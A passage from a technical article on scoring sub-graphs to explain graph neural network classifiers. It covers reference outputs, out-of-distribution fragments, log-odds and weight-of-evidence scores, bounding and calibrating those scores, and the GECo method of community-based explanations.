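The second candidate is the whole graph with neutral features at every node. GraphSHAP-IQ starts from the model's output on this graph, and its scores add up to the normal prediction minus that output. Keeping the graph's usual size and links makes the input more natural but also leaves structural evidence in it. In BA-2Motifs, for example, a graph with a house motif still contains the house. If the neutral features were averages, the graph would be identical to the original, and the total evidence would be zero.

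The method of calculating the neutral value also matters. *GRAPHSHAP* notes that explainers for other kinds of data typically use the mean or the median over the dataset. The mean atom in a molecule might be 70% carbon and 30% oxygen, which matches no real atom. If more than half of the atoms are carbon, the median atom type is carbon, which is real, but replacing atoms with carbon may itself add evidence for a class.

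The third candidate is the base rate of the class, meaning its share of the training graphs. It is easy to explain and requires no strange input, but it is not computed from the model's outputs. The model that treats cycles as "not houses" would give a meaningless fragment a high probability of "cycle". Compared with a base rate of 0.50 in a balanced dataset, that probability would make the fragment appear to contain evidence for the class. A reference computed from the model, such as its average output on random background pieces of about the same size, handles this case better.

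No candidate is right for every model, so it is sensible to calculate two and check whether any piece supports the class under one and opposes it under the other.

### Why small pieces are unlike the training data

A classifier that is accurate on whole graphs may not be accurate on sub-graphs. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) finds that changes in graph size, structure or node features can each make a trained model fail. Cutting out a sub-graph changes the size and structure, and it also changes the node features if these include degrees that are recomputed. The sub-graph is then out of distribution, meaning unlike the graphs the model was trained on, so the model's output may mean little.

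Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate the gap with the NO₂ group, which has only two bonds. They say the molecules around it have hundreds of edges. That looks too high, since molecules in the mutagenicity data that Amato and colleagues used average 61 edges, but even 61 is far more than two.

Removing even one edge can leave a graph unlike any the model was trained on. In *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020) trained a classifier to tell whether a random tree had cycles or cliques (groups of nodes that are all linked to each other) attached, and it reached 99% accuracy. In one graph, the occlusion method picked out an edge outside any clique as the best evidence for a clique. Deleting this edge split the graph in two, whereas all the training graphs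 were connected. Occlusion's accuracy on cycles was 0.39, no better than random guessing at 0.41, but on cliques it was 0.86, compared with 0.58 for guessing. Trees are a hard case because deleting any of their edges disconnects the graph. Removing one community from the 15-node graph does not cause this particular problem.

Faber and colleagues concluded that explanations should use only graphs that fit the training distribution. Their own method compares the node vectors of the whole graph with those of other whole graphs, and never runs the model on a fragment. It searches for the nodes that make the graph similar to its own class and different from the other class. It scored 0.78 on cycles and 0.99 on cliques.

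A changed label after a removal is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) studied counterfactual explainers on a task with trees and cycles. Several produced graphs that still resembled trees but that the classifier labelled "cycle", probably because the inputs were unusual. The paper's own method, XPlore, produced graphs closer to real cycles, but some of the effect remained.

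These outputs are real behaviour of the model, so there is some reason for an explanation to report them. *Graph Classification with GNNs* (2024) notes that a GNN may give either label to a kind of graph that was missing from its training data, and that the label can reveal what the GNN learned. Suppose the positive training graphs contain an orange, a blue and a green node that are connected. If the model also labels a graph positive when the three nodes are present but not connected, it has learned to detect their presence. This inference works because the test graph differs from the training graphs in one known respect. A cut-out community differs in size, links and degrees all at once, so a surprising output has too many possible causes.

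The length (norm) of the graph vector may be a warning sign. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) rewired a growing share of the edges in test graphs, keeping the numbers of nodes and edges fixed, and found that the norm and the accuracy fell together. A user could therefore compare a piece's norm with the range in training graphs. This comparison would be less informative with a sum readout, because the norm then also depends on the number of nodes. The experiment also did not involve small pieces.

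### Building more natural inputs

The simplest remedy is to attach the sub-graph to a background from another graph. *MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) takes the candidate explanation from one graph, picks a second graph at random, removes that graph's own explanation, and joins the rest to the candidate with a few random edges. The classifier then runs on the combined graph. If the background carries no information about the class, any change in the output should come from the candidate explanation.

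Zhang and colleagues compared the graph vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. On BA-2Motifs, the similarity between the whole graph and the correct explanation alone was 0.58, and mixing raised it to 0.90. On MUTAG, a mutagenicity dataset, it rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Explanations also improved, as measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge of the correct explanation ranks above a randomly chosen other edge (0.5 is guessing). PGExplainer's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.92 on BA-2Motifs, but only from 0.84 to 0.87 on MUTAG, a gain well within the variation between runs.

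The method comes with a proof that mixed graphs follow the training distribution, but the proof assumes that the explanation and background are independent. They are independent in the artificial graphs, but in a molecule the atoms around a group depend on the group, and a random bond may be chemically impossible. A mixed graph also contains the nodes of both originals, so it is about twice the usual size.

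ProxyExplainer, the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, generates the background instead. One network reconstructs the piece, a second produces a variation on the rest of the same graph, and the classifier runs on the two combined. They compared both the correct explanations alone and the generated graphs with the original graphs, adding up the distances in degrees, clustering and spectrum (a summary of overall structure). On MUTAG, the total was 1.03 for the explanations alone and 0.32 for the generated graphs. On Benzene, the totals were 1.15 and 0.34.

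These graphs are clearly more natural, but that is not enough. Training rewards the generator for staying close to the original graph, and the original graph would score highest on closeness. It would also keep its label whichever piece the user was testing. The closer the generated background is to the original, the more of the original evidence it may contain.

The third approach changes the model. STORE, by Chen, Ni and colleagues, first finds a large explanation with an ordinary explainer. It then makes copies of the training graphs with higher weights on the edges inside the explanation, and trains a substitute classifier on the originals and copies together. The explainer runs again on the substitute, and the cycle repeats up to three times with smaller explanations. With PGExplainer, STORE raised AUC from 0.67 to 0.76 on BA-2Motifs and from 0.53 to 0.77 on MUTAG. On Benzene, GNNExplainer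 did slightly worse with STORE than without it.

The resulting explanation describes the substitute model, which may differ from the original. The paper proves that the two models share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and each graph has only one valid explanation. A molecule with two benzene rings violates the second condition. On MUTAG, the original classifier stayed accurate when the edges of the known toxic groups had low weights, which suggests that it relied partly on the background. The substitute relied more on the known groups, so its explanations agree better with the chemists' answer but may hide what the original model was doing.

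The same paper casts doubt on the size of earlier gains. Previous studies usually trained one classifier and reran only the explainer, but Chen, Ni and colleagues trained a new classifier for each of ten runs. The table compares their AUC values with those in the 2024 ProxyExplainer paper.

| Explainer | BA-2Motifs, 2024 | BA-2Motifs, 2025 | MUTAG, 2024 | MUTAG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
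| MixupExplainer | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ProxyExplainer | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

ProxyExplainer lost its lead on both datasets, although it stayed ahead of MixupExplainer on the other three in the re-test. The values are probably lower because results from one trained classifier don't reliably predict results from another. Rivalry is an unlikely reason, since the two papers have the same lead author.

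All three remedies were designed for methods that learn masks, and mixing is the easiest to adapt to scoring fixed pieces. The user can attach a community to the backgrounds of, say, 20 other graphs and average the outputs. Running the same 20 backgrounds without the community gives a matching reference output. This takes 40 runs instead of one and is most useful for pieces whose isolated output looks surprising.

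### Eight outputs for the example graph

The 15-node graph has three communities, so there are eight ways to keep or delete them. Suppose the user extracts the sub-graph for each combination, keeps the edges between the remaining communities, and uses the output for neutral features as the reference. The earlier assumption that C alone gives 0.3 no longer applies.

| Communities kept | Positive probability | Type of run |
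|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | Reference output |
| A | 0.90 | A in isolation |
| B | 0.50 | B in isolation |
| C | 0.10 | C in isolation |
| A and B | 0.98 | C removed |
| A and C | 0.60 | B removed |
| B and C | 0.20 | A removed |
| A, B and C | 0.90 | Whole graph |

A alone gives 0.90, and removing it drops the output to the reference level of 0.20, so A is sufficient and necessary. B looks neutral against a base rate of 0.50 but supports the positive class against the reference. C opposes the positive class, since removing it raises the output from 0.90 to 0.98. B and C together give exactly 0.20, the same as no evidence, although each alone moves the output away from 0.20.

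## Turning model outputs into bounded scores of class evidence

In the 15-node graph, deleting community C raises the positive probability from 0.90 to 0.98, a change of 0.08. Deleting B lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60, a change of 0.30, so B looks almost four times as important as C. On the log-odds scale the two changes are nearly equal, at 1.69 and 1.79. Users therefore have to choose a scale before comparing pieces, and some scales also need a limit for cases where the model is almost certain.

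### Four scales for the same output

Papers on explanation use the probability $p_c$ of a class c, its natural logarithm (the log-probability), the raw logit $z_c$ that enters the softmax, or the log-odds:

$$L_c = \ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

The log-odds is 0 at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. With two classes it equals the difference between the two logits, because the softmax denominators cancel. (Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which make every value 1.44 times as large.)

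The table shows three falls in probability, all of 0.08.

| Fall in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.69 |
| 0.50 to 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 to 0.02 | 1.61 | 1.69 |

In the first row, the probability of the other class grows fivefold, from 2% to 10%. In the second, it grows only from 50% to 58%. The two changes are equal in probability, but the first is five times as large in log-odds. In log-probability, the second is larger. The size of a log-probability change also depends on which class the user picks. When the probability of the positive class falls from 0.98 to 0.90, that of the negative class rises from 0.02 to 0.10, and the log-probability changes by 0.09 for the positive class and 1.61 for the negative class. The log-odds changes by 1.69 for both, with opposite signs.

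Ying and colleagues' GNNExplainer explains a chosen label by minimising that label's negative log-probability. It also penalises large masks, so the scale of the output determines how much extra output justifies one more edge. Without the penalty, log-probability and log-odds would favour the same mask, because both rise whenever the probability does.

A score based on the raw positive logit can count a piece as strong support even when the piece changes no probabilities, for example by adding 2 to both logits. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, a 2026 paper on graph kernel networks (models that compare parts of the input with learned example graphs), explains the raw logit of the predicted class. For node classification, *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) mixes scales. It ranks edges by the gradient of the predicted class's logit but evaluates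 the ranking by changes in probability, so an edge that moves all the logits together would rank high and then appear useless in the evaluation.

One can check how much the choice of scale matters by measuring the same model runs on several scales. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) does this with the target logit, the probability and a "margin" that is identical to the log-odds. It compares two rankings of edges on nine graph-classification datasets, one built by deleting edges and the other by silencing the messages that pass along them. Which ranking did better could depend on the scale.

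In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021), Kumar and Chandran found similar disagreements in a much simpler model, which has two variables and whose log-odds is a plain sum. They divided credit between the variables for the log-odds, the probability and the final yes-or-no decision. The three explanations could differ in their starting point, in the sign of a variable's score and in which variable was more important. For instance, when both variables have their average values and the model leans towards "yes", both scores are zero for the log-odds but positive for the probability and the decision.

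The right scale seems to depend on the use. A bank that wants to estimate its expected losses needs probabilities. For a chemist who discards every molecule scoring 0.5 or higher, a fall from 0.50 to 0.42 matters more than one from 0.98 to 0.90 because it changes the decision. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly different parts of the graph influence the model, because near 0 and 1 the softmax turns even large differences in the logits into small differences in probability.

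### Weight of evidence

The log-odds also has a long history as a measure of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good popularised the weight of evidence from 1950 onwards, developing an idea that goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878. It measures how far some evidence e speaks for a hypothesis h. Bayes' rule gives the probability of h after seeing e, and of its opposite $\bar h$:

$$P(h\mid e) = \frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)} \qquad\qquad P(\bar h\mid e) = \frac{P(e\mid \bar h)\,P(\bar h)}{P(e)}$$

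Dividing the first by the second removes P(e), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(\bar h\mid e)}}_{\text{posterior log-odds}} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{P(h)}{P(\bar h)}}_{\text{prior log-odds}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \bar h)}}_{\text{weight of evidence}}$$

The weight of evidence is therefore the posterior log-odds minus the prior log-odds. It is also the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if h is true than if h is false.

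Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, give the example of a doctor who knows that a fever roughly doubles the odds of flu. The weight of evidence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever share of patients have flu. The fever raises the probability of flu from 5% to about 10% if 5% of patients have it, and from 50% to 67% if half do. The probability depends on both the evidence and the base rate, which even experts often neglect.

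Alvarez-Melis and colleagues built a tool that explains a classifier in these terms and interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who used it. Most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with the idea of a prior class probability, even though the tool separates it from the evidence.

*The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) uses "weight of evidence" both for the log-odds of a statement and for the amount by which new information changes those log-odds. When the model runs on community B alone, it outputs a positive-class probability of 0.50, so B's weight is 0 in the first sense. In the second sense it is +1.39, the increase in log-odds from the reference output of 0.20.

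The second sense is more useful for scoring pieces. The class evidence score of a piece S is the log-odds on the piece minus the log-odds of the reference output:

$$s_c(S) = L_c(S) - L_c(\text{reference})$$

| Community | Probability alone | Log-odds | Score against 0.20 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +2.20 | +3.58 | 36 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.00 | +1.39 | 4 |
| C | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.81 | 0.44 |

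The last column may be the easiest to explain. Compared with no evidence, community A multiplies the odds of the positive class by 36, and C cuts them to less than half. Changing the reference to 0.50 would subtract 1.39 from every score without changing their order.

Good suggested ±2 as a rule-of-thumb threshold for evidence worth showing, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 7. Only A passes this threshold. However, the rule was meant for real likelihood ratios, and these scores are a weaker measure of evidence.

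### Why an isolated run is only an analogy

A piece's weight of evidence compares the class's share of the graphs containing that piece with the class's share of all graphs. Running the model on the piece alone instead gives the model's output for that piece.

Even when a classifier detects benzene rings perfectly, a sub-graph's score in isolation can differ greatly from the evidence it provides when found in a molecule. Suppose half of all molecules have a benzene ring. Every molecule with a ring contains three carbon atoms in a row, and suppose 60% of the other molecules do too. Finding three carbons in a row is then mild evidence for a ring, with a weight of ln(1/0.6) ≈ +0.51, and raises the probability from 0.50 to about 0.63. But a molecule of only three carbon atoms has no ring, and a good classifier should be nearly certain of that. If it returns 0.02 and the reference output is 0.50,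 the isolated score is −3.89. The model is right in both cases, because the first concerns any molecule that contains the three carbons and the second concerns a molecule with no other atoms.

Calculating the true weight requires knowing how likely the piece is within each class. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in an earlier paper, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, that a classifier does not provide this unless it is a generative model, which describes how each class produces its data. They first used a simple generative model of breast tumours. It predicted that a tumour was malignant because the cells' concavity and compactness counted strongly towards malignancy, outweighing the starting log-odds, the radius and the area, which all counted slightly against it. For a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, they had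 to train a second network to estimate how likely each square of pixels was for each digit.

The equivalent for graphs would be a model of how likely any sub-graph is in each class, which is hard to build for molecules but much easier for artificial graphs when we know how they were generated. *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (2026) studies a benchmark where the task is to find the nodes of a small pattern hidden in a larger host graph. It scores each candidate sub-graph with an approximation to a real log-likelihood ratio, which compares the hypothesis that the candidate is the pattern with the hypothesis that every node belongs to the host. The score has terms for the links within the candidate, the links between the candidate and the rest of the graph, and the number of places where the pattern could sit. Picking the best-scoring candidate reached 99.1 on 2,000 validation graphs, without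 a GNN. Running a GNN on an isolated sub-graph gives a score with no counterpart to the terms for outside links, because cutting out the sub-graph deletes those links.

So the score of +3.58 for community A describes how the model responds to A relative to its response to nothing. It does not mean that graphs containing A have 36 times the odds of being positive.

### Scores from removal

A removal run gives a second score, the prediction difference:

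$$d_c(S) = L_c(G) - L_c(G \setminus S)$$

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko introduced this use of the weight of evidence in 2008 for classifiers of tabular data. Since most classifiers need a value for every variable, they simulated removing a variable by averaging the predictions over its possible values, giving common values more weight. In 2017 Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues extended the method to images. They simulated removing a patch of pixels by sampling replacements that were likely given the surrounding pixels.

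In a naive Bayes classifier, removing a variable gives its true weight of evidence. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé, 2023) derives this result. Naive Bayes treats variables as independent within each class, so the terms for the other variables cancel and the prediction difference reduces to the log-likelihood ratio of the removed variable's value. This is not guaranteed in a GNN, because message passing mixes information between nodes.

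| Community | Isolated score | Removal, in log-odds | Removal, in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.58 | +3.58 | +0.70 |
| B | +1.39 | +1.79 | +0.30 |
| C | −0.81 | −1.69 | −0.08 |

Removing C from the full graph has twice the effect of adding it to an empty one. The probability column does not show this because the output is already 0.90 and has little room to rise.

The isolated scores add up to 4.16, but the whole graph scores only 3.58. True weights of evidence add up only if each part's weight takes the earlier parts as given, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show with the chain rule of probability. Model outputs also add up if each community's score is the change in output when it is added to the earlier ones. Adding the communities in the order A, B, C gives steps of +3.58, +1.69 and −1.69, and the order C, B, A gives −0.81, +0.81 and +3.58. Both sum to 3.58, but B and C get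 different scores in each. The Shapley value averages each community's steps over all orders.

When removal involves several replacement backgrounds, the user can average the probabilities and then convert the mean to log-odds, or convert each probability first and average the log-odds. Lemaire and colleagues note that the two options give different results. If two runs return probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, their mean is 0.745, which has a log-odds of 1.07. Their individual log-odds are 4.60 and 0, which have a mean of 2.30. Averaging the probabilities first is closer to the idea of not knowing what the rest of the graph looks like, and it keeps one very confident run from dominating the result. Averaging the log-odds makes more sense if the aim is to measure a typical effect over many backgrounds. A report should state which order it used, since the same runs can produce either score.

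### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, "evidence for c" can mean evidence against all the others together or against a particular rival r. In terms of the logits, these are

$$L_c = z_c - \ln\sum_{k\neq c} e^{z_k} \qquad\qquad L_{c/r} = \ln\frac{p_c}{p_r} = z_c - z_r$$

Their main advantage over the raw logit is that adding the same constant to every logit changes neither score. They also have an advantage over the log-probability. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) shows that in naive Bayes the log-probability of a class includes a term for how common the input is overall. This term is the same for every class, so it doesn't help choose between them, and it cancels in the log-odds.

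In the three-class example, piece P gave probabilities of 0.50 for "cycle", 0.45 for "wheel" and 0.05 for "grid". Piece Q gave 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 for the same classes.

| Evidence for "cycle" | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Against both other classes | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Against "wheel" | +0.11 | +1.50 |
| Against "grid" | +2.30 | 0.00 |

The top row seems to show that P is neutral and Q slightly opposed to "cycle", but zero is the wrong neutral point here. A model with no preference among K classes gives each a probability of 1/K, and the log-odds of any class against the rest is then

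$$\ln\frac{1/K}{1-1/K} = -\ln(K-1)$$

This is −0.69 for three classes and −2.20 for ten. Relative to −0.69, P scores +0.69 and Q scores +0.49, so both support "cycle". The correction is unnecessary for the rival form, where an even chance always scores 0, and for scores that already subtract a reference output from the same model, because the reference supplies the neutral point.

The strongest rival dominates the score against all other classes. P is far ahead of "grid", but this barely raises its score because "wheel" is close behind. The rival form avoids this problem. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) derives that form to explain which of two goals a person's actions point to.

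Neither form works well with hundreds of classes. Evidence for one disease against a hundred thousand others is too vague, and a hundred thousand separate comparisons are too many. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest ruling out groups of classes in steps, such as first bacterial diseases and then all but one of the viral ones. For piece Q, the evidence for "cycle or wheel" against "grid" is only ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, and the evidence for "cycle" against "wheel" is 1.50. However, someone has to choose the groups, and different groups would give different explanations.

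Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé summarised a piece's influence on all classes in one number by adding up its absolute scores for every class. P would get about 3.4, but the total would not show that two thirds of it is evidence against "grid". In their 2026 paper, Lemaire and Clérot advise against the sum when the direction of the evidence matters and keep one score per class.

### Keeping the scores finite

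The log-odds is infinite when a probability is exactly 0 or 1. Rounding can produce these values because computers store probabilities with limited precision. With the usual 32-bit numbers, a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logits differ by more than about 17.

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) meet the same difficulty in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*. They run an explainer many times on one input and use the share of runs that select the same variables as a probability. The log-odds of that share are 4.6 if 99 of 100 runs agree but infinite if all 100 do, so one run can turn a moderate score into an unusable one. They prove that the weight of evidence for the explainer's average choice goes to infinity as the runs become more alike.

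Computing the log-odds directly from the logits, without converting them to probabilities, avoids part of the problem. Logits of 30 and 0 then give a log-odds of 30. However, that means odds of ten trillion to one, which no training set could justify, and one such value can dominate an average over many graphs. A bound is therefore still useful, and there are several ways to impose one.

**Clipping** replaces any probability below a small number ε with ε, and any above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the log-odds stays between −13.8 and +13.8. Pieces within these limits keep their exact scores, but all pieces beyond the same limit get the same score. People often choose ε to avoid a software error and then forget about it, but it determines the limits. An ε of 0.001 gives ±6.9 and one of 0.01 gives ±4.6, so the average score of a set with a few extreme pieces can depend mostly on ε.

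**The Laplace correction** replaces p with

$$p' = \frac{pN+1}{N+K}$$

where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of classes. The formula comes from estimating probabilities by counting, and it acts like one additional imaginary example of each class. With N = 1,000 and K = 2, a probability of 1 becomes 1,001/1,002, and the log-odds can't exceed 6.9. The correction moves every output slightly towards 1/K. It preserves the order of the pieces, although near the limit the differences become tiny.

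It has a sensible motive, since a model trained on few examples has less basis for extreme confidence. But a neural network's probability is not a count, so the analogy is loose. The same output can also get a different score when the training set grows. With 12,000 examples the cap would be 9.4. For more than two classes the limits are lopsided as well:

$$-\ln(N+K-1) \;\le\; L_c \;\le\; \ln\frac{N+1}{K-1}$$

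With ten classes and 1,000 examples, this allows scores from −6.9 to +4.7.

**Squashing** applies a smooth function that levels off at both ends. The hyperbolic tangent is a natural candidate because it runs from −1 to 1. But applying it to half the log-odds has an unexpected result:

$$\tanh\frac{L}{2} = \frac{e^{L}-1}{e^{L}+1} = \frac{p-(1-p)}{p+(1-p)} = 2p-1$$

The middle step uses $e^L = p/(1-p)$. The output is the probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The falls from 0.98 to 0.90 and from 0.50 to 0.42 are therefore equal again, at 0.16 each, which defeats the purpose of taking the log-odds.

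| Probability | Log-odds | Clipped at 10⁻⁶ | Laplace, N = 1,000, K = 2 | tanh(L/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 0.96 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 6.81 | 0.9998 |
| 1 | infinite | 13.82 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

Squashing the score after subtracting the reference is more defensible. Communities A, B and C then get +0.95, +0.60 and −0.38. These scores are still on a probability scale, but for a model whose reference output is 0.50. B's score of 0.60 corresponds to a probability of 0.80, which is the result of multiplying even odds by 4. Squashing first and subtracting afterwards would instead give twice the difference in probability, or +1.40, +0.60 and −0.20.

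The order also matters for clipping. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a reference of 0.20, clipping first allows scores from −12.4 to +15.2, so evidence for the class can reach a larger magnitude than evidence against it. Clipping the finished score instead gives symmetrical limits.

A softmax over the pieces also produces bounded numbers, and the explainer in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* applies one to its node scores. The resulting scores are all positive and sum to 1. For the three communities, a softmax would give 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. Community C, which is evidence against the class, would appear to have no influence. A softmax is therefore suitable for colouring a picture, but not for a score meant to show evidence against a class.

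A reasonable procedure for most purposes is to compute the log-odds from the logits, subtract the reference, and clip the result at about ±7, which corresponds to odds of 1,100 to 1. Dividing by 7 puts the scores between −1 and 1 without changing their proportions, so A, B and C become +0.51, +0.20 and −0.12. Reporting how many pieces hit the limit is also useful. If many do, the strongest pieces can no longer be ranked, and either the limit is too tight or the model is far too confident.

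### Temperature and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the graphs it labels with a confidence of 0.90 have that label. The standard way to correct an overconfident model is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a temperature T before the softmax. A T above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split.

With two classes, the log-odds is the difference between the two logits, so the temperature divides every score by exactly T. The table shows the effect of T = 2 on the removal scores.

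| Community removed | Log-odds, T = 1 | Log-odds, T = 2 | Probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.58 | +1.79 | +0.70 | +0.42 |
| B | +1.79 | +0.90 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| C | −1.69 | −0.85 | −0.08 | −0.13 |

In log-odds, all three effects halve, so their proportions stay the same. In probability, the effects of A and B shrink while that of C grows, because the calibrated output is further from 1. The stable proportions are a strong reason to use log-odds when comparing pieces of one graph. However, log-odds scores scale with the logits, so their size has no absolute meaning. A model with twice the logits of another makes the same decisions, but its pieces score twice as high. Thresholds such as ±2 and clipping limits such as ±7 are therefore more comparable between models after calibration.

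With three or more classes, the score for a class against one other class still scales exactly with 1/T, where T is the temperature, but the score against all other classes combined does not. Changing the temperature can therefore change how sub-graphs rank by the combined score, because a lower temperature gives the strongest competing class more influence.

Other calibration methods can damage the ranking even with two classes. *In-n-Out* (2024), a study of GNNs that predict missing links, measured how well the models ranked true links before and after calibration. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, one model scored 52.2 both before calibration and after temperature scaling, but 37.0 after isotonic regression and 24.3 after histogram binning. The last two methods replace a range of outputs with a single value, which creates ties. They could therefore give several communities in a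 graph the same score even though the model's outputs for them differ.

Unequal class weights in training have the simpler effect of shifting the model's log-odds. If errors on the positive class count three times as much as errors on the negative class, the positive log-odds rise by roughly ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Subtracting the same model's reference output largely removes this shift, but subtracting the log-odds of the base rate leaves it in every score.

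Calibrating a model on whole graphs also does not guarantee that it is calibrated on pieces of them. *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift* (2026) describes calibrators for a malware detector that adjust the output according to the graph's size, density and division into communities. A single community cut from a graph differs from the whole in all three respects, so such a calibrator would correct the two differently, and part of the difference between their scores would come from the calibrator. Using the same temperature for every run, including the reference, avoids this.

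## Scoring the communities of a graph one by one

In the 15-node graph, the three communities A, B and C were given before scoring. A real graph requires an algorithm to find the communities and a rule for choosing which ones score high enough to enter the explanation. GECo, the method from Amato and colleagues, finds the communities with a standard algorithm and chooses among them by comparing each score with the average.

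### Finding communities by modularity

Modularity measures how good a proposed division of a graph into communities is. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as a sum over the communities s:

$$Q = \sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

L is the number of edges in the graph, $l_s$ is the number inside community s, and $d_s$ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside s. The second is the share expected if edges joined nodes at random while every node kept its degree. Subtracting the second term gives a single community of all the nodes a score of 1 − 1 = 0. Otherwise, this would always be the best division, because every edge lies inside that community.

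Take two triangles with one edge between them. The graph has seven edges. Each triangle has three edges inside, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. Treating the triangles as two communities gives

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.357$$

The number of possible divisions grows too fast to try them all. GECo therefore uses the greedy algorithm that Clauset, Newman and Moore describe in *Finding community structure in very large networks* (2004). It starts with every node as its own community and repeatedly merges the two communities whose union raises Q the most. Merging communities 1 and 2, with $l_{12}$ edges between them, changes Q by

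$$\Delta Q = \frac{l_{12}}{L}-\frac{d_1 d_2}{2L^2}$$

Merging two communities with no edge between them never produces a gain, so the algorithm only considers linked pairs. The table shows its steps on the two triangles. Nodes 1 to 3 form one triangle, nodes 4 to 6 form the other, and the extra edge connects nodes 3 and 4.

| Merge | Change in Q | Q afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (six single nodes) | – | −0.173 |
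| 1 with 2 | +0.102 | −0.071 |
| {1, 2} with 3 | +0.163 | 0.092 |
| 5 with 6 | +0.102 | 0.194 |
| {5, 6} with 4 | +0.163 | 0.357 |
| The two triangles | −0.357 | 0 |

Clauset and colleagues show that Q has a single peak during this process, so the algorithm can stop as soon as no merge raises it. A widely used implementation, NetworkX's *greedy_modularity_communities*, stops there by default. The 2004 paper's formula for the starting values gives half the true change in Q, while its later update rules use the full change, which matters to anyone who programs the algorithm from the paper.

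According to Clauset and colleagues, a Q above about 0.3 is a good sign of real community structure. Fortunato and Barthélemy add that random graphs can reach high values by chance, so Q means little without a comparison to random graphs of the same size. GECo does not make this comparison. The Erdős–Rényi graphs in its test data have backgrounds with no real communities, but the algorithm still divides them.

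### The steps of GECo

Given a trained classifier and a graph, GECo works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the whole graph and note the predicted class.
2. Find the communities with the greedy algorithm.
3. Cut out each community and run the classifier on it alone.
4. Store the probability of the predicted class for each community, and take the mean of these probabilities as the threshold.
5. Keep every community whose probability is above the threshold. Their nodes together form the explanation.

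Both papers allow the median as an alternative threshold, but Calderaro and colleagues used the mean in their experiments. Scoring a graph with k communities takes k + 1 runs of the classifier.

Amato and colleagues justify using communities by pointing out that, in a GNN, nodes in a dense group exchange most of their messages with each other. A classifier that has learned to recognise a structure should therefore respond strongly to the community that contains it. Cutting out a community also removes few edges by definition, so the node vectors inside it change less than they would in an arbitrary piece of the same size.

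In the 15-node graph, the isolated runs gave probabilities of 0.90 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.10 for C. GECo keeps only communities that score above the mean, which is 0.50 here, so it keeps only A. This is a good answer, since A was both sufficient and necessary. GECo drops B because its score equals the mean, although B raises the odds of the positive class fourfold compared with no evidence.

Whether B is excluded also depends on how the algorithm divides the rest of the graph. If it had split C into two communities that each scored 0.10, the mean would have fallen to 0.40 and B would have entered the explanation, even though B itself was unchanged.

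### What the mean rule keeps and drops

The mean rule ranks communities against each other regardless of whether any of them supports the class. A fixed threshold on the class evidence score avoids this problem. The table compares the two methods, using the reference output of 0.20 and a threshold of +2, the level Good suggested for evidence worth showing.

| Probabilities of the communities | Evidence scores | Mean rule keeps | Fixed threshold keeps |
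|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | +3.58, +1.39, −0.81 | the first | the first |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | +5.98, +5.28, +4.86 | the first | all three |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 | −0.81, −1.56, −2.09 | the first | none |
| 0.80, 0.80 | +2.77, +2.77 | none | both |
| 0.95 (one community) | +4.33 | none | the whole graph |

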